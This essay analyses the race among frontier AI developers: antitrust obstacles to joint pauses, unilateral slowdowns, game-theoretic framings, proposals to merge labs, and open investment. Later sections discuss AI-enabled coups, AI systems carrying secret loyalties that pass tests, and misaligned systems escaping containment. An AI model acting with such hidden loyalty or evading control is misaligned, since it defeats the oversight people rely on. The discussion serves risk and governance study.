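The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for breaking them, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at set levels of capability, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A more modest solution is official guidance on when safety agreements would be judged under the rule of reason. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

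Antitrust law is less of an obstacle when companies hold back without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms each stop, without any promise, because they can see that the other will follow. Their model suggests that companies could achieve a good deal of restraint by publishing reliable evidence of what they are doing and reacting to each other. This works only if firms can quickly detect when another stops, which AI companies currently can't do.

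### Could companies slow down by themselves?

Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent this, whatever its rivals do. He supports a position that its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He criticises Amodei for proposing that everyone wait 60 to 90 days while unilaterally adopting a wait of only 14 days.

Anthropic replied in June that if it stopped alone, a different company would lead and little else would change. If the least cautious developers then caught up, everyone could be less safe. But a company that stops also removes the danger its own systems pose. In Gan's model, this reduces risk substantially even though the two rivals continue. Anthropic's reply is more convincing if it is much safer than the companies that would replace it, but outsiders have little way to judge whether it is.

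Amodei also stays in the race because he believes that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. For example, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

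This mechanism is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research. But a rival that copies a slowdown gives up progress, and it may gain a lead by carrying on. Amodei admits that a race to the top works best when the careful company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current safety practices far from adequate.

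Amodei's theory also implies that one company stopping by itself could achieve more than Anthropic said in June. If a company's example can change its rivals' behaviour through their staff and customers, a delay that puts it at a disadvantage should set a stronger example than a new policy document. The six-week delay is a small test of this.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

The companies' own statements describe an assurance game, although Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if it knew that its rivals had stopped, whereas a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing.

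Such statements are weak evidence, because in either game a company gains if its rival holds back, so it benefits from sounding willing to hold back too.

The companies' conduct is more informative, but neither game in its simple form predicts that a company will hold back alone, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did for a time. One explanation is that each pause had a benefit that partly made up for the delay. OpenAI needed to regain control of its own systems, and Anthropic wanted to protect a valuable model from theft. Another is that the danger was great enough to make a short wait worthwhile whatever rivals did, as it is for a firm with a small lead in the most dangerous region of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

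Some participants may be playing neither game. A company or government that thinks the danger is small prefers a race to a joint slowdown, so better verification gives it no reason to stop. Bessent's remarks and Huang's dissent fit this description better than they fit an assurance game. OpenAI's reported lobbying against audits might too, although a company could oppose a badly designed audit and still want a slowdown. One participant that prefers to race may be enough to keep the others racing.

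The table gives some observations that would help to separate the two games.

| Observation | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable evidence shows that all rivals have slowed down | The remaining company slows down too | It keeps its pace or speeds up |
| Companies can check each other but face no penalties | A joint pause lasts | Companies break it when they expect to gain a lasting lead |
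| Companies say what they need | Ways to verify a pause | Penalties that bind everyone, including themselves |

The companies' requests are mixed evidence on whether they are in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it expected the others to. The signatories of the July statement asked for tools to make a slowdown possible, which would be enough in such a game. By November Amodei was asking for a law that could block training, which makes more sense if he expects companies to break their promises. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts that getting every frontier developer to agree will be hard.

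The exchange of perplexity scores is a modest sign of an assurance game, since Anthropic responded to openness by being open too. But companies that meet repeatedly can also cooperate for a while in a prisoner's dilemma, because each expects the other to retaliate. The two games would differ most clearly late in the race, when a company thinks it can gain a lead so large that retaliation no longer matters. A more immediate test is what OpenAI and Google do before Anthropic resumes pretraining. If they announce comparable delays and evaluators confirm them, that would be evidence for an assurance game. If they use the six weeks to pull ahead, Anthropic will have less reason to wait next time.

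## The proposal to merge developers into one project

If rivalry makes AI companies hurry, merging them should let them slow down. In Li Gan's model of three racing companies, replacing them with a single decision-maker cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. OpenAI offered a voluntary version of this in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it is still competing. Under other proposals, governments would create the single project.

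### A national project

The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as an advocate of an American version for AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

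Bostrom describes how the United States could reduce several companies to one. It could require a licence for frontier projects and grant one to only one company, or force the companies to merge and waive antitrust law. It could also use its influence over the chip supply to hold back projects abroad. A merger would remove one legal obstacle to slowing down, because a single company could do so without an agreement between competitors that might break antitrust law. But if the government planned to put the leading company in charge, the companies might race harder beforehand to take the lead.

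The commission's project would end competition among domestic developers in order to win a race with China, which is a very different aim from giving safety research time to catch up.

No such merger has happened. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is a group of officials with no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). A report from June said the government could take stakes in major AI companies, a milder form of state involvement that would leave the companies separate (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

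Full public ownership has advocates too. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control.

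The companies have chosen to cooperate while staying separate. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares to the organization through which American brokers regulate themselves. The three hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

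### An international project

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which its member countries fund and govern together. In 2024 Daan Juijn and colleagues at the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI" that would give the European Union a say in how AI is developed.

Bostrom thinks a jointly run project could be fairer than an American one and more acceptable to other powers. But it would need enormous public funding and might be slow to set up. It would also be hard to keep secrets with staff from many countries, a problem that CERN's physicists do not face. Above all, it would not end the race unless every capable country also agreed to give up its own projects and ban private ones. When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, no international organisation ran a frontier project.

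Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, has since used the name more loosely, for a collective response by scientists to AI that would not merge the developers.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a different model in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The model draws on Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network and gave countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment. Forethought attributes most of the proposal's benefit to two features, a monopoly on developing AGI and limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

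Intelsat is a poor precedent for the monopoly because the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network, Intersputnik. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress, and its author has no current plans to take it further.

### One western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most detailed comparison of having one AGI project for the United States and its allies with having several.

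| | Effect of having one project | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing between western companies** | Less | Whether regulation could reduce it anyway |
| **Racing with China** | Unclear | Whether China would speed up too |
| **Security against theft** | Unclear | Whether one project would attract worse attacks |
| **Concentration of power** | More | Whether checks on the project would last |

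Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing between western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project could still compete. A merger would also remove the reasons rivals have to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

The effect on China depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose a merger pooled the computing power of three equal companies. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, tripling it is worth about nine and a half months of growth. The project could spend that time on safety without falling behind where each company would have been on its own. That would add substantially to the 6-to-12-month lead that Dario Amodei attributes to the United States.

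But China could merge its own developers in response, perhaps faster. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project. Hadshar and Davidson add that a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause at the critical moment.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and better access to government protection. It would also be a more valuable target, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal the project's models.

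They think merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and the case for merging depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose a merger cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but added 3 percentage points to the risk of an equally bad dictatorship. It would be worthwhile only if the takeover risk without a merger exceeded 15%.

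Their view that regulation could restrain the race between Western companies looks somewhat optimistic two years later, because the White House accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

They also consider whether rising training costs will make the industry merge regardless of what anyone prefers. They reply that if AGI earns more than twice its training cost, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. One developer might instead pull so far ahead that its competitors no longer matter. To prevent this, governments could require the leader to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

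Hadshar and Davidson think the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. They suggest a central project that only trains and tests basic models, which private companies then adapt and sell. They also suggest keeping several companies but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable system. Amodei's proposed law, which would let outside testers block training, is close to the second suggestion.

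### Coups with the help of AI

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examined the danger from concentrated power in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who seizes a country today needs the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group might be able to seize power without that help.

The report identifies three sources of danger. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it served that person while appearing to serve everyone. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

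Having several developers helps most against secret loyalties in AI systems and exclusive access to the best systems. Experts at a rival company may be able to detect a secret loyalty, and people who resist a coup may be able to get comparable AI from another developer. A company with competitors also has to sell its best systems to keep its customers, whereas a single project could keep them for itself.

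Several companies have more leaders who could attempt a coup than one merged project would, so keeping them separate helps only if the other companies can stop a leader who tries. The same condition applies to misaligned AI systems.

If people staged a coup with an AI they could still correct, they would not have lost control of it in the strict sense. But an AI with a secret loyalty is as hard to detect as a misaligned one, since both can behave well in tests. Outside scrutiny therefore helps against both, and a merger would leave fewer outsiders able to provide it.

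The original Manhattan Project shows how weak oversight of a secret national project can be. Even Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Private companies have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Gibbons compares their chief executives' power to release dangerous models with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A merger would leave one person with this power instead of several. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

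*AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralisation, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to maintain across many developers than within a single project.

### How reliable would a merged project have to be?

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each of three rivals has a 10% chance of building a misaligned system that escapes its control. The table shows the failure rate below which a merged project would be safer than the three separate companies combined. The last row covers the case where rivalry has doubled each company's risk.

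| Three rivals | One failure is enough for disaster | Containment needs two sound systems | Containment needs one sound system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each, independent | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% each, partly shared cause | 19.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 10% each, wholly shared cause | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% each, independent | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |

If one project's failure is enough to cause a loss of control, and failures are independent, the merged project could be more than twice as likely to fail as each rival and still reduce the danger. But if one sound system can contain two faulty ones, the merged project would have to be a hundred times less likely to fail than each rival to reduce the danger.

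The second target is probably too strict, because tests on current models suggest that companies' systems share some faults. But in the partly shared case, a merged project that used the same methods would still have the 5% risk from the common cause. Even if it removed every other fault, it would be about as dangerous as three rivals with perfect containment. To do better, it would have to use its extra time to fix the shared fault.

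Containment may also work only some of the time. Let *c* be the probability that it works when at least one system is sound. With independent failures at 10% each, the rivals' total risk is

0.1% + (1 − *c*) × 27%.

The next table shows how high *c* must be for three rivals to be as safe as a merged project.

| Merged project's risk | Rivals at 10% each | Rivals at 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 81% |
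| 5% | 82% | 91% |
| 1% | 97% | 99.6% |

A merger that only restored each company's normal caution, lowering its risk of losing control from 20% to 10%, would be worthwhile unless containment worked more than about 80% of the time. Nobody has measured how often containment would work against systems more capable than today's. This calculation also leaves out coups and foreign rivals.

### What extra time can and cannot fix

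A merged project could share every safety result immediately and assign its researchers to different problems, whereas three separate companies may now be repeating the same work. It could also delay a system without losing customers to a domestic rival. Separate companies could get part of the research benefit by publishing their safety work, but delaying a system without losing customers to each other requires a merger or a limit that binds them all.

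Extra time helps only if the project notices a problem. A merged project would have no rival whose disclosures could prompt it to look for one, as OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to do. One mistaken judgement about safety would also apply to every frontier system in the country.

The project could replace some of this scrutiny by having separate teams train different systems and test each other's work, and outside evaluators could help too. But its leaders could overrule the teams or dismiss the evaluators, which they couldn't do to a competitor. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a project from ignoring such checks once it had enormous power.

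A merger of developers also does nothing about competition among the firms that use AI, which drives Andrew Critch's production web.

### Bostrom's alternative: open investment

Bostrom proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, under the rules of the country where each company is based. Foreign rivals could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. Governments could reserve shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI.

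The main danger for foreign investors is that the United States might seize a successful company. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests treaties, legal protections and data centres in several countries. He also describes a technical safeguard in which the data centres run only while enough countries keep sending coded approval, so that no single country could stop them, but a large group could.

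He argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the United States. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92 and an American national project at 0.96. Both are extremely unequal, and he reaches the second figure by generously assuming that all Americans would have an equal say.

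Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there are several, shared ownership could still weaken the race between them, because a country or investor with a stake in a rival loses less if the rival wins. An investor with equal stakes in every company would not care which one won. In the 2013 model, which Bostrom co-wrote, shared ownership would lower the teams' enmity. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the earlier worked example, the risk of disaster would fall from 60% to 50%.

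Managers may care a great deal, however, and they decide how fast to develop AI. Small shareholders also have little influence over Alphabet and Meta, where a few people hold controlling stakes. Bostrom accepts that owning shares would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects today, though it might make those projects less urgent. His proposal also depends on governments to set the safety rules. Without those rules, wider ownership could simply put more money into the race.

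### The case for more competition

In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Corrigan (2025) argues for the opposite of a merger. He says competition makes established firms improve their products and encourages start-ups to try new ideas. CSET recommends more competition among suppliers of computing power, fairer conditions for smaller developers, and open channels for distributing AI products.

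CSET mainly worries that a few powerful companies will stifle innovation and leave the United States behind China. The commission that called for a new Manhattan Project was also concerned about China. The two disagree about whether one project or many would advance faster, but settling that would not show which is less likely to lead to a loss of control. If CSET is right that competition speeds up innovation, its policies could intensify the race that the models in earlier sections describe.

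CSET's warning about a fragile "digital monoculture", in which everyone depends on a few companies' systems, is the part of the case against a merger most relevant to safety. A merger would leave everyone dependent on a single project. But more companies would not necessarily bring more variety, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers share wrong answers almost as often as models from the same one. A new company that trains on the same text by the same methods adds to the race but doesn't provide much of an independent check.
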